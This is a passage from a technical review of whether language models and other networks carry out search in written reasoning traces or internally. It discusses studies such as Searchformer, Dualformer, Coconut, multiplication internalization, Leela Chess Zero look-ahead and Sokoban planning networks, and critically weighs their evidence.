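Matsutani and colleagues looked at the texts as well as the scores. They compared published models with four training histories: a base model, one with reinforcement learning, one fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and one with both. Each model wrote 256 attempts per problem. The researchers grouped attempts with similar wording and counted the groups separately for correct and incorrect answers. These are the average numbers of correct and incorrect groups per problem:

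| Benchmark | Answers | Base | Reinforcement learning | SFT | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Correct | 4.4 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2024 | Incorrect | 88.2 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 22.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Correct | 4.4 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Incorrect | 97.1 | 41.1 | 67.2 | 16.5 |
| AMC 2023 | Correct | 15.1 | 8.0 | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| AMC 2023 | Incorrect | 52.3 | 21.0 | 36.1 | 7.6 |
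| HumanEval (programming) | Correct | 23.6 | 5.8 | 48.9 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Incorrect | 54.4 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 |

The mathematics results are for models with 1.5 billion parameters and the programming results are for models with 7 billion. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of incorrect groups in every case, partly because the models made fewer mistakes. It also reduced the number of correct groups in every case except AIME 2024 after SFT. The trained models gave more correct answers than before, so this reduction is good evidence that reinforcement learning concentrates the model on fewer ways of writing a solution. This narrowing would also explain why a base model can catch up when both models get many attempts.

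SFT increased the number of correct groups on all four benchmarks. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches strategies the base model lacked, but their measure compares strings of characters, so it can count the same strategy twice if the wording differs. The models also came from different developers, who used different data and amounts of training. The counts support using SFT before reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from them how much of the new variety is search.

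The researchers also grouped sentences by type and traced how the models moved from one type to another. Both kinds of training made the models return more often to types they had already used. Backtracking would produce such loops, but so would repeated checking or simple repetition.

### Where the backtracking goes

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* compares the two methods on one model and the same set of training problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned to write long reasoning texts from a larger model's traces. The researchers trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, and fine-tuned another on correct traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then had each model make 100 attempts at each of 80 new problems, and counted backtracks by searching for phrases such as "Wait, no":

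| Backtracks per attempt | Original model | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Incorrect attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
| All attempts | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |

Reinforcement learning left the overall amount of backtracking almost unchanged but shifted it towards correct attempts. Correct attempts also grew longer, from 3,594 to 5,399 tokens, while the average length of all attempts stayed near 7,140. SFT made attempts longer overall but reduced backtracking in both correct and incorrect ones. Some of that reduction may reflect wording, because the teacher model could express its corrections in phrases that the text search missed.

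The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning redirects backtracking to problems that the model can solve, but the figures could be similar even if the model backtracked exactly as before. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 39.4 to 54.1 per cent, so many attempts that would have failed now count as correct. If these attempts averaged 31.4 backtracks, the average for failed attempts, they alone would raise the average for correct attempts from 12.9 to about 18. Comparing attempts at the same problem would show how much of the increase comes from a change in how the model backtracks.

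On new problems of the kind used in training, the SFT model got 58.4 per cent correct, more than the reinforcement learning model. On problems from textbooks and lecture notes, the original model scored 8.8 per cent, the SFT model 10.1 and the reinforcement learning model 14.4. On problems from research papers, the scores were 19.1, 19.5 and 25.0 per cent. Training on the model's own attempts therefore seems to have generalized better than training on a stronger model's traces.

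The success rate within five attempts fits the idea that SFT expands a model's range and reinforcement learning narrows it, but only on problems like those in training, where SFT raised the rate by 14.4 points and reinforcement learning by 6.0. On the textbook problems, reinforcement learning raised it by 8.4 points and SFT by only 1.6. Within five attempts, then, reinforcement learning did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve, though five attempts are too few to test Yue and colleagues' claim about large numbers of attempts.

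Some of the improvement is unrelated to search. The researchers had another language model classify the errors in failed attempts at the 20 problems where performance improved most. After reinforcement learning, factual errors, such as misremembered physics or a misread question, fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per failed attempt, while mathematical and logical errors stayed about as frequent. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore be better recall. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a smaller model that had already received much more reasoning training, and struggled to improve it at all.

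## Training models to write less of the search

Qin and colleagues' Countdown model improved when its training traces left out the last step of look-ahead. Other researchers have removed far more of the written search, in some cases all of it. A model that stays accurate may be doing the missing search internally, but there are other possible explanations. Suppose a model answers the puzzle with 2, 5, 9 and 11 by writing 5×11=55 straight away. It may have compared 5×11 with 9×5 in its activations and rejected 9×5 as a dead end. It may have learned which opening steps usually work, so it seldom has to search. Or it may rely on regularities in its training puzzles that don't hold elsewhere.

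Testing a model on a new kind of puzzle would show whether it relies on a memorised regularity. It is harder to tell whether a model is searching internally or just making a good first guess. One way is to use puzzles in which the step that looks most promising fails, because a model that only guesses should do badly on them. Another is to intervene on the network's activations, as described earlier.

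### Keeping the shortest successful traces

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained models from random weights to solve mazes and Sokoban puzzles by writing out an A\* search. The swapped-trace experiments later used the same format, in which each line is a "create" or "close" step with two costs. In Sokoban, a state consists of the positions of the worker and the boxes, and the heuristic is the sum of the distances from each box to its closest dock. Unlike the traces in Stream of Search, these include the heuristic values, so the preceding text determines each next line, except where A\* may break ties at random.

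When A* broke ties in a fixed order, the models reproduced the trace and the route for over 90 per cent of new mazes without a wrong token, though the texts ran to thousands of tokens. Models trained on routes alone needed large training sets to come close. With 100,000 examples or fewer, they did much worse, and adding parameters hardly helped. A search-trained model with 15 million parameters did better than a much larger route-only model trained on ten times as many examples. The gap also grew with the size of the maze.

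In Sokoban the gap was smaller. These are the percentages of 200 new puzzles for which at least one of 64 sampled answers was an optimal solution:

| Training text | 45 million parameters | 175 million | 757 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 86.8 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| A* traces | 90.8 | 93.2 | – |
| A* traces, then three rounds of shortening | 93.7 | – | – |

The last row is Searchformer. To produce it, Lehnert and colleagues had the search-trained model write 32 traces for each training puzzle. They replaced the original trace in the training data with the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution, if that one was shorter. They fine-tuned the model on the new data and repeated the process twice. The final model's traces were on average 26.8 per cent shorter than those of A*. The researchers describe this as fewer search steps, although they counted tokens. The reduction in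 length is much larger than the uncertainty they report, but the gain in accuracy, from 90.8 to 93.7 per cent, is only slightly larger.

The 26.8 per cent covers only optimal answers. Failed attempts may be much longer. A later evaluation by some of the same researchers averaged over all answers and found that three rounds of shortening cut the length by only about 9 per cent, from 3,600 to 3,283 tokens.

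The traces could get shorter without any of the search moving inside the model. The A* solver in these experiments chose at random between equally promising states, so some traces were short by luck. Training on the shortest ones would teach the model to choose better between ties, which amounts to a better first guess. But better tie-breaking can shorten a trace only so far, because with an estimate like the one used here, A* has to examine every state whose f-value is below the cost of the best solution. A program could therefore replay Searchformer's traces and count how many of these states are missing. If none were missing, better tie-breaking would explain the whole reduction. If many were, the model would have stopped following A*, and we could ask whether it judged those states internally or just skipped them. Lehnert and colleagues report the lengths of the traces but not this count.

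### Dropping parts of the trace

Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, shortened the traces before the model learned from them. They had noticed that Searchformer's traces only sketched the search, which suggests that it did omit some states. Each time a training example came up, a program chose one of five versions at random:

- the complete A* trace
- the trace without its "close" lines
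- the same, also without the costs
- the same, with 30 per cent of the "create" lines removed as well
- no trace at all, only the solution

For mazes, the complete trace came up 45 per cent of the time and the bare solution 5 per cent. The first token of the answer tells the trained model whether to write a trace, so the researchers could test one model both ways. On 30×30 mazes, they counted a success if any of 64 answers was a shortest route:

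| Model | Trace written | Shortest route found (per cent) | Average trace (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on solutions only | No | 30.0 | – |
| Dualformer | No | 80.0 | – |
| Trained on complete traces | Yes | 93.3 | 1,538 |
| Dualformer | Yes | 97.6 | 854 |

The 50-point gain without a trace is the more surprising result, since bare solutions made up only 5% of the examples. Mixing only complete traces with bare solutions worked less well in every proportion the researchers tried, so the partly shortened traces must have contributed.

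We can't tell from these figures how often a single answer succeeds. In 14 per cent of the mazes, only one or two of the 64 answers were optimal, and there the repeated sampling did much of the work. (Su and colleagues also report a quality score of 0.906, which they define as an average over single answers. It can't be one, because only 85.7 per cent of the mazes had three or more correct answers.)

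Su and colleagues suggest that the solutions-only model was memorising routes, because it found fewer than two different correct routes per maze, compared with about 18 for Dualformer. This is weak evidence, because the test mazes were new and a model that could find the best route might also keep giving the same one.

Their test on unfamiliar mazes is more informative, and Dualformer did badly on it. They trained a model on 20×20 mazes in which 30 to 50 per cent of the cells were walls. Even when writing traces, it solved none of the mazes with 10 or 20 per cent walls. It did well on most rectangular mazes, so it hadn't simply memorised the shape of the grid. Su and colleagues attribute the failure to the shorter descriptions of mazes with few walls. Whatever the cause, a general search procedure should still work when a maze has fewer walls. They report no such test for answers without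 a trace, where memorised regularities would matter most.

The Dualformer paper also did not test whether the gain when the model writes no trace depends on the content of the training traces. In the swapped-trace experiments, training on traces of other mazes also made small models far better at finding routes. Training Dualformer on swapped traces would show how much of the 50-point gain comes from general practice with grids and walls. One could then look for internal search by sorting the mazes by how far the shortest route departs from the direct line to the goal. A model that guesses by heading for the goal should fail more often as the detours get longer.

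The researchers also fine-tuned two language models on worked mathematical solutions with random steps removed. Accuracy on MATH rose from 16.9 to at most 18.6 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 19.7 to 20.5 per cent for Llama-3-8B. These gains are small. Worked solutions also contain few dead ends, so the result is more about shortening explanations than about search.

### Learning successful paths and forgetting failed ones

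A search tree also yields training text with no search in it at all. Ni, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting*, cut such trees into separate paths, each running from the start of the puzzle to a final total. A checker marked each path as correct or failed. For a problem x, a correct path y⁺ and a failed path y⁻, the training loss is

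−(1−α) log p(y⁺ | x) − α log(1 − p(y⁻ | x))

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second grows when the model gives a failed path a high probability. The weight α has to be very small (at most 0.001 in these experiments) because good and bad paths often begin alike. In the example puzzle, 5×11=55 leads to 48 if the next step is 55−9, but many other next steps lead to failure, so a large α would discourage the correct first step.

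They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models on up to 500,000 four-number Countdown puzzles. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 puzzles with new targets, where each fine-tuned model wrote a single path:

| Method | Solved (per cent) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, single path | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| No fine-tuning, Tree of Thoughts | 25 | 90 |
| Fine-tuned on the model's own correct paths | 32.5 | 0.5 |
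| Fine-tuned on all correct paths, with forgetting | 57.4 | 0.5 |

The 180-fold reduction in inference time, from 90 minutes to half a minute, comes from writing one path instead of running an external search, so ordinary fine-tuning achieves it too. The figure excludes training time. The forgetting term added little. When the correct paths came from breadth-first and depth-first solvers, the model solved 56.1 per cent of puzzles without the term and 57.1 per cent with it. Most of the improvement came from the solvers, which found a correct path for 86 per cent of the training puzzles, compared with 38 per cent for the model's own attempts.

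A model that writes no dead ends thus solved more Countdown puzzles than the Stream of Search model, which wrote out whole searches. But the model without dead ends was also much larger and had already been trained on mathematics. Memorised answers can't explain its success, because it also solved 42 per cent of 100 puzzles from Game of 24, the version of Countdown in which the target is always 24, and none of its training puzzles had that target. Tree of Thoughts with the original model solved 28 per cent. A model trained directly on Game of 24, but with far fewer puzzles, solved only 30.2 per cent.

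The finding on learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, helps distinguish a better guess from internal search. Fine-tuning on single paths at the rate Qwen2.5-Math's developers had originally used reduced the model's success with external search almost to zero. Much lower rates preserved that ability but made single paths less accurate, so Ni and colleagues had to train separate models for the two uses. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning weakened the model's ability to judge whether a partial solution is promising, which Tree of Thoughts requires.

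The model got worse at judging partial solutions after fine-tuning. If it had moved a search into its activations, we might expect it to have got better, so the result suggests that its first guess improved instead. This evidence is indirect because the model may still judge the states internally but have lost the ability to express its judgement in the form the program requires. Probing the model before and after fine-tuning for whether 48 is still reachable from 2, 11 and 45 would help show whether it lost the judgement or only the ability to express it. Ni and colleagues report no such measurement.

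### Removing the steps a few tokens at a time

There is much better evidence that a network can learn to do a calculation internally after first learning to write it out. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with a model that multiplied by writing out the partial products. They then trained it further, removing eight more tokens from the front of the written steps on each pass through the training data, until only the answer was left. For 12×34, the model at first writes 48 and 360 before 408, then only part of that working before the answer, and finally just 408.

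GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with 99 per cent accuracy, while the same model trained on answers alone scored zero. There are about 8×10¹⁷ such pairs, and the model trained on 808,000, so it can't have memorised the products. The process is fragile. Removing 16 tokens at a time made training fail, and of two runs that differed only in their random starting point, one succeeded and the other failed. Removing steps from the end worked much worse. Deng and colleagues think this is because the network can spread the computation for early steps across all the positions in the question, while late steps depend on earlier results and have few positions left.

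Mistral-7B solved 51 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after it had been trained to stop writing out its reasoning steps. It solved 68 per cent when it wrote the steps and 38 per cent when it was trained without them. Evidently, it had not learned to do all of the reasoning internally.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traced the attention patterns of a multiplication model trained by stepwise removal. The first layer computes products of pairs of digits and stores them at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer retrieves the ones needed for each digit of the answer. The work on Searchformer and Dualformer lacks this kind of measurement. We can't infer from the multiplication result that search moves inside the network as readily, because multiplication is a fixed procedure in which nothing has to be tried and rejected.

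*Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that the success of such training varies with the task and the method. It compares the training to that of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program whose network learned to predict the moves that a tree search had selected. The program then used those predictions to guide further searches, so the comparison best fits training that improves a model's first guess.

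### Continuous vectors in place of words

A model that writes a step has to choose particular words, even if several were likely. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, which removes this restriction. The model feeds the last layer's vector back as its next input instead of turning it into a token. Training replaces written steps with vectors in stages, starting with the first step, much as in stepwise removal. The loss covers only the remaining text, so a vector doesn't have to represent the step it replaced.

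Hao and colleagues tested a fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about made-up categories. Each puzzle lists facts, such as that every bompus is a wumpus, and asks which of two categories an individual belongs to. Answering requires following a chain of three to six facts among many that lead elsewhere. They made the model switch from vectors to words after one or two vectors, and measured the probability it gave each possible next category. After one vector, the most likely category had a probability of 0.33. After two, the model gave 0.87 to a category that could not be reached through that one. They concluded that a vector can hold several possible steps at once, so that the model performs something like a breadth-first search.

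Their own comparisons cast doubt on this (correct answers, in per cent):

| Method | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Trained on answers only | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Coconut's training stages, but no vectors | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Coconut's training stages, with a fixed pause token for each vector | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Stepwise removal | 98.2 | 30.0 |

On ProsQA, nearly all the gain remains without the vectors, so it must come from the training stages. The vectors do help on GSM8K, but that task requires calculation more than search.

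In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) later removed the vectors from four models fine-tuned to use them, and performance on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. When they translated the vectors into words, the final answer dominated from the start, whereas a model that wrote its steps favoured the next step first and the answer only at the end. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also found that disturbing the vectors had little effect, and *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues from causal tests in chess that the weights rather than the vectors do the computation.

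Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, also controlled for the training data. They trained each model to answer directly, in written steps and through vectors. On ProsQA, Coconut's advantage over direct answers was 22 points for separately trained GPT-2 models, but it disappeared when the same model used both methods. They also point out that the category to which the early vectors gave the highest probability was usually the model's final answer, so what looked like a search narrowing was a rise in the probability of an answer the model already had.

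These tests rule out a search that depends on the vectors, but not one that happens while the network processes the question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call the models' solution a shortcut because the answer is available after a single forward pass. A search within that pass would produce the same probe results, and they say they did not test whether the steps had moved into the layers. One could distinguish a search from a shortcut by using puzzles in which the wrong category has as many links as the right one, so that only following the chain gives the answer, and by tracing which categories the layers represent along the way.

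Small models trained from random weights behave differently. On a simplified ProsQA, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that a two-layer model scored 94.5 per cent with its vectors and 13.8 per cent without them. The drop may overstate how much the search depends on the vectors. The model had learned to name the first category on the path after one vector, the second after two, and so on, so without vectors it may have named a category from the wrong point on the path. That would explain why it scored far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers.

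The content of the vectors is better evidence. The correct next category had the highest probability, but the wrong categories reachable at that point also had substantial probability. This alone could reflect uncertainty about a single step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe earlier work by Zhu and colleagues on a similar two-layer model, in which the nth vector resembled the categories reachable in n steps more than the unreachable ones. A breadth-first search would produce this pattern, because it carries every open branch forward. To confirm that the model searches this way, researchers would have to erase one branch from a vector and check that the categories beyond it disappear from the next vector.

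## Search inside a single forward pass

An internal search has to finish within the network's fixed number of layers. A network with 15 layers can carry out only about 15 rounds of dependent computation in one pass, while a written search starts a new pass with every token and can run as long as there is room for text. (Continuous vectors also allow extra passes.)

The limit applies only to operations that depend on one another. Within a layer, the network works on all positions at once, so it can examine many states in parallel. In four-number Countdown, three rounds of arithmetic would cover the whole tree, so depth is probably not the main obstacle, even if each round takes a few layers. But the network would also have to store hundreds of states that don't appear in the prompt, which is only a few tokens long. In a graph or on a game board, every node or square already has a place in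 the input where the network can store its results. That may be why the clearest evidence of internal search comes from graphs and games.

Nearly all the networks described below learned without written examples of search. They show what a network can do in its activations, but training on search traces may not produce the same abilities.

### Sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers to choose the next node on a path. The hardest problems required looking 20 steps ahead, too far to reach by following one connection per layer. To learn how the networks did it, the researchers changed individual attention weights and checked which ones affected the answer. They then altered node names and positions in the input to find what information each of those weights depended on.

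The networks had learned to compute, for every node at the same time, which other nodes can be reached from it. Take the graph with the arms 7→3→18→12 and 7→9→25→4, where the goal is 4. At first, the network stores only direct connections, so the set for 9 contains 25 and the set for 25 contains 4. In the next layer, attention copies the set for 25 into the set for 9, which now contains both 25 and 4. The set for 3 contains 18 and 12. Only the set for 9 includes the goal, so 9 is the right first step. (The network can also work from the other end, storing the nodes from which each node can be reached.)

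Each merge can double the distance covered, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the path's length. The method explores every branch at once, including those that don't lead to the goal, so it never needs to backtrack.

Saparov and colleagues looked for this pattern on 2,000 new graphs and found it on almost all of them, but did not find it in an untrained network. The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, because six layers were more than the training problems required. This may explain why a network trained on problems with up to 12 steps of look-ahead also managed 13 and 14 steps but no more. A network that always merged the largest available sets should have gone further. The researchers acknowledge that the networks may also use other methods or heuristics.

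The doubling works because the network can combine short paths into longer ones. If 25 is reachable from 9 and 4 is reachable from 25, then 4 is reachable from 9, regardless of which fact the network computes first. A hard Sudoku has no obvious equivalent, since later deductions depend on the digits placed earlier.

The choice of training graphs mattered a great deal. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did badly on problems that needed five steps of look-ahead, even though its training had included a few. The researchers had to build graphs in which long look-ahead was as common as short look-ahead and simple heuristics didn't work.

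Even with such graphs, the share of training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. The researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, with 236 million examples per run. They then fixed the graph size at 31 nodes and made the networks wider. Larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but network size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to reach a good one.

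Saparov and colleagues show that a transformer can have enough layers for a search and still fail to learn it. They also conclude that making transformers larger will not by itself give them robust search, which goes well beyond the evidence. Most of their networks used 16 numbers to represent each position and had one attention head per layer, and they say that much larger models might behave differently.

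They also trained networks on depth-first traces. Each network received a graph and the nodes visited so far, and had to predict the next node in the search, which could mean backtracking. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, as one would expect if most of the search happens in the text, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples, though more computation in total. They report the analysis of reachable sets only for networks trained without traces, so we don't know whether the trace-trained ones also looked ahead internally.

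### What extra layers add to a written search

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove how many layers a depth-first search needs when the model writes out each node it visits. Their theorems, which they also checked in the proof language Lean, concern a simplified transformer without the separate feed-forward layers that language models have.

Even moving from one node to the next is hard for a single layer. The prompt lists each connection as a source followed by a target, such as 9 and then 25. To find where 9 leads, the model has to locate 9 as a source and read the next token. With two layers, the first can label each token with the one before it, so 25 is labelled 9. The second layer then looks for tokens labelled 9 and leaves out those the search has already visited. Without these labels, a single layer has to carry far more information to the output.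 In a dense graph with N nodes, it needs on the order of N² bits, compared with N log N per layer for two layers.

Two layers are therefore enough for a complete depth-first search, as long as the model writes it out. Additional layers let the model look ahead before choosing a branch. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can check whether the goal lies within

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. Four layers see 3 steps ahead, six see 9 and ten see 129. The doubling comes from the same merging of reachable sets that Saparov and colleagues found in trained networks.

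In this construction, the text records where the search has been and the layers examine what lies just ahead, so the model can avoid writing some of the dead ends. This could explain why Qin and colleagues' Countdown model improved when its traces left out the last step of look-ahead. The search can still be long, because the model may go far down the wrong branch if the goal lies beyond the horizon. Ma and Sojoudi separate the horizon from any claim about total search time.

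They also prove that training on depth-first traces can find the two-layer solution, which the model then applies to new graphs. The proof assumes that the traces are presented in a suitable order and that training uses an idealised form of gradient descent. Few other results in this area concern training on traces. But the proof covers only the two-layer model, which doesn't look ahead. For deeper models, they show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training on traces would find them.

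### Predicting more than the next step

Training on finished solutions fails on the path-star task because the model can copy each node from the previous one. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, changed the training objective and kept the finished solutions. For each example, they hid a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trained the model to minimise

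−log p(hidden tokens | visible tokens)

Sometimes the model is given most of a route and has to fill a small gap. At other times it has to predict a step without being given the ones before it, so it can't continue from the previous cell. It may also be given the end of the route and have to work backward. When it solves a new maze, it still writes the route from start to goal, one token at a time.

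The researchers tested it on the mazes from the Searchformer experiments, using 100,000 training mazes. These are the percentages of new mazes for which the model wrote exactly the reference route:

| Training | Parameters | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, hidden tokens | 8 million | 98.5 | 95.2 | 85.5 |
| Routes, next token | 15 million | 93.6 | 39.0 | 13.3 |
| Routes, next token | 175 million | 94.9 | 53.5 | 19.3 |
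| A* traces, next token | 175 million | 98.5 | 90.4 | 70.2 |

The last three rows are Lehnert and colleagues' published results, so the comparison mixes two training set-ups. In a more controlled test on a different kind of maze, Nolte and colleagues trained two models with 8 million parameters each. On 30×30 grids, the model trained to predict hidden tokens solved 93.8 per cent of mazes, compared with 18.8 per cent for the model trained to predict the next token. On small grids, the next-token model fitted its training mazes quickly but did poorly on new ones.

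Some of the advantage depends on storing each token's position with 32-bit precision. With 16-bit precision, the score fell from 93.8 per cent to about 40. The architectures also differed, because the next-token model did better with the decoder-only design that most language models use.

A small model trained without search traces did better than one over 20 times its size that learned from A* traces. Traces may therefore help partly by getting around the weakness of next-token training on finished routes, which a different training objective can also do. Nolte and colleagues didn't examine the small model's activations, so it is unknown whether it searches internally. At the first junction of a large maze, the model has to choose a direction long before the route reaches the goal. It could compute which cells connect to the goal, or rely on regularities in how the program generated the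 mazes.

### Chess without a search program

Chess is a harder test because no model can memorise more than a tiny fraction of its positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine. For each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This gave about 15 billion training examples, which contained the results of Stockfish's searches but not the lines it had examined.

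The model reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Human opponents often resign lost positions, while programs play on and exploit the model's occasional tactical mistakes. In the researchers' own tournament, the model was rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish that had labelled its training data was rated 2711. The model fully solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memory can't account for the score.

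The model's rating of 2895 relied on many passes per move rather than one, because a program runs the model once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest score. The rating also reflects some help from Stockfish. The model had trouble finishing won games, because many moves looked equally winning and it had no record of which plan it had been following. When its five best moves all scored above 99 per cent, the researchers checked the position with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirmed the result, played Stockfish's choice among the five.

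Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in smaller models while keeping the number of parameters the same. Models with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent of puzzles, and those with two or four layers did much worse. If the network searched one move deeper with every few layers, we might expect the improvement to continue past 16. But training may have been unable to extend the search, or the 32 layers may each have been too narrow. We can't tell from a strong rating alone whether a network looks ahead or has very good intuition.

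### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of the network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search. The paper studies the network without tree search, so it picks each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a position in its input, much as a language model treats tokens, so researchers can see what it stores on each square. Its training data included the results of tree searches by an earlier version of the engine, but not the steps of those searches.

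The experiments use 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, since these are more likely to require look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 while computing the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activations on one square with those from the altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this on the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They excluded the altered square and the square of the first move from the comparison. Among the other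 61 squares, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Zeroing one attention weight in this head reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe predicted the later move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

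This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. Jenner and colleagues don't call it search, because they studied only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question in 609 positions where the network was about evenly divided between two moves. Disrupting the square of one move's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other move. So the choice depends on what comes after each option, as it would in a search. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, but the signal was weak by then. Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

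Even a correct look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different, usually safer move. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found were also present in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.

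The researchers think the cause is a bias toward safe play that becomes dominant in the last layers. When they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent.

But the change did more than release solutions the network had already found. It solved 519 additional puzzles on the general set, and about 45 per cent of these had not been solved by any layer before, based on the percentages that Sandmann and colleagues report. Chess puzzles often reward aggressive play, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them whether or not it had looked ahead. The evidence that the later moves were represented and affected the probability of the right move is more convincing than the 71.7 per cent. This evidence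 means that a wrong answer doesn't prove the network failed to find the right one, which is a problem for any test of internal search that relies on scores alone.

### Plans and backtracking in Sokoban

The most complete account of internal search comes from studies of networks that play Sokoban. The network in these studies, DRC, is recurrent and isn't a transformer. It runs through its three layers three times before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it doesn't work in a single pass. It learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of solutions or searches.

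Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from the activations at each square whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. As the routes developed, some parts grew forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. In one example, the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

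The network also performs better when it has more time to compute. Showing it the starting position ten times before it has to move raises its success rate by 4.7 per cent. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more computation before it pushes a box. They could also use its activations to predict its actions about 50 steps ahead.

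A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how the network stores and builds the plan. The researchers could read the plan without a probe. The network's state consists of 96 grids the size of the board, and 59 of them record future movements. If the value at a square is high in a grid for "right", a box on that square will later move right. Clearing these 59 grids lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while clearing 37 randomly chosen movement grids lowered it by 41.3 per cent. When the researchers edited the movement grids to represent a different plan, the player took the intended new action in 88.1 per cent of cases.

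The weights between the grids extend a route by one square at a time, with a bias toward continuing straight ahead. At a wall or other obstacle, the network inserts a negative value. The same weights then carry this value back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace it. This is backtracking in the sense used for written search, but it happens in the network's activations. The researchers also found the same kinds of grids and weights in four other networks that they trained separately.

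The researchers used this account to change what the network could do. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, where routes are short. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let it maintain longer routes and solve a 40×40 puzzle. A network that had only memorised patterns would be unlikely to improve this way from a single adjustment.

A language model can't use this arrangement directly. The Sokoban network applies the same weights repeatedly, so its search can continue for as many rounds as the game allows. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the model would have to learn the same operation separately in many layers to backtrack many times.

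### Planning and pattern use in language models

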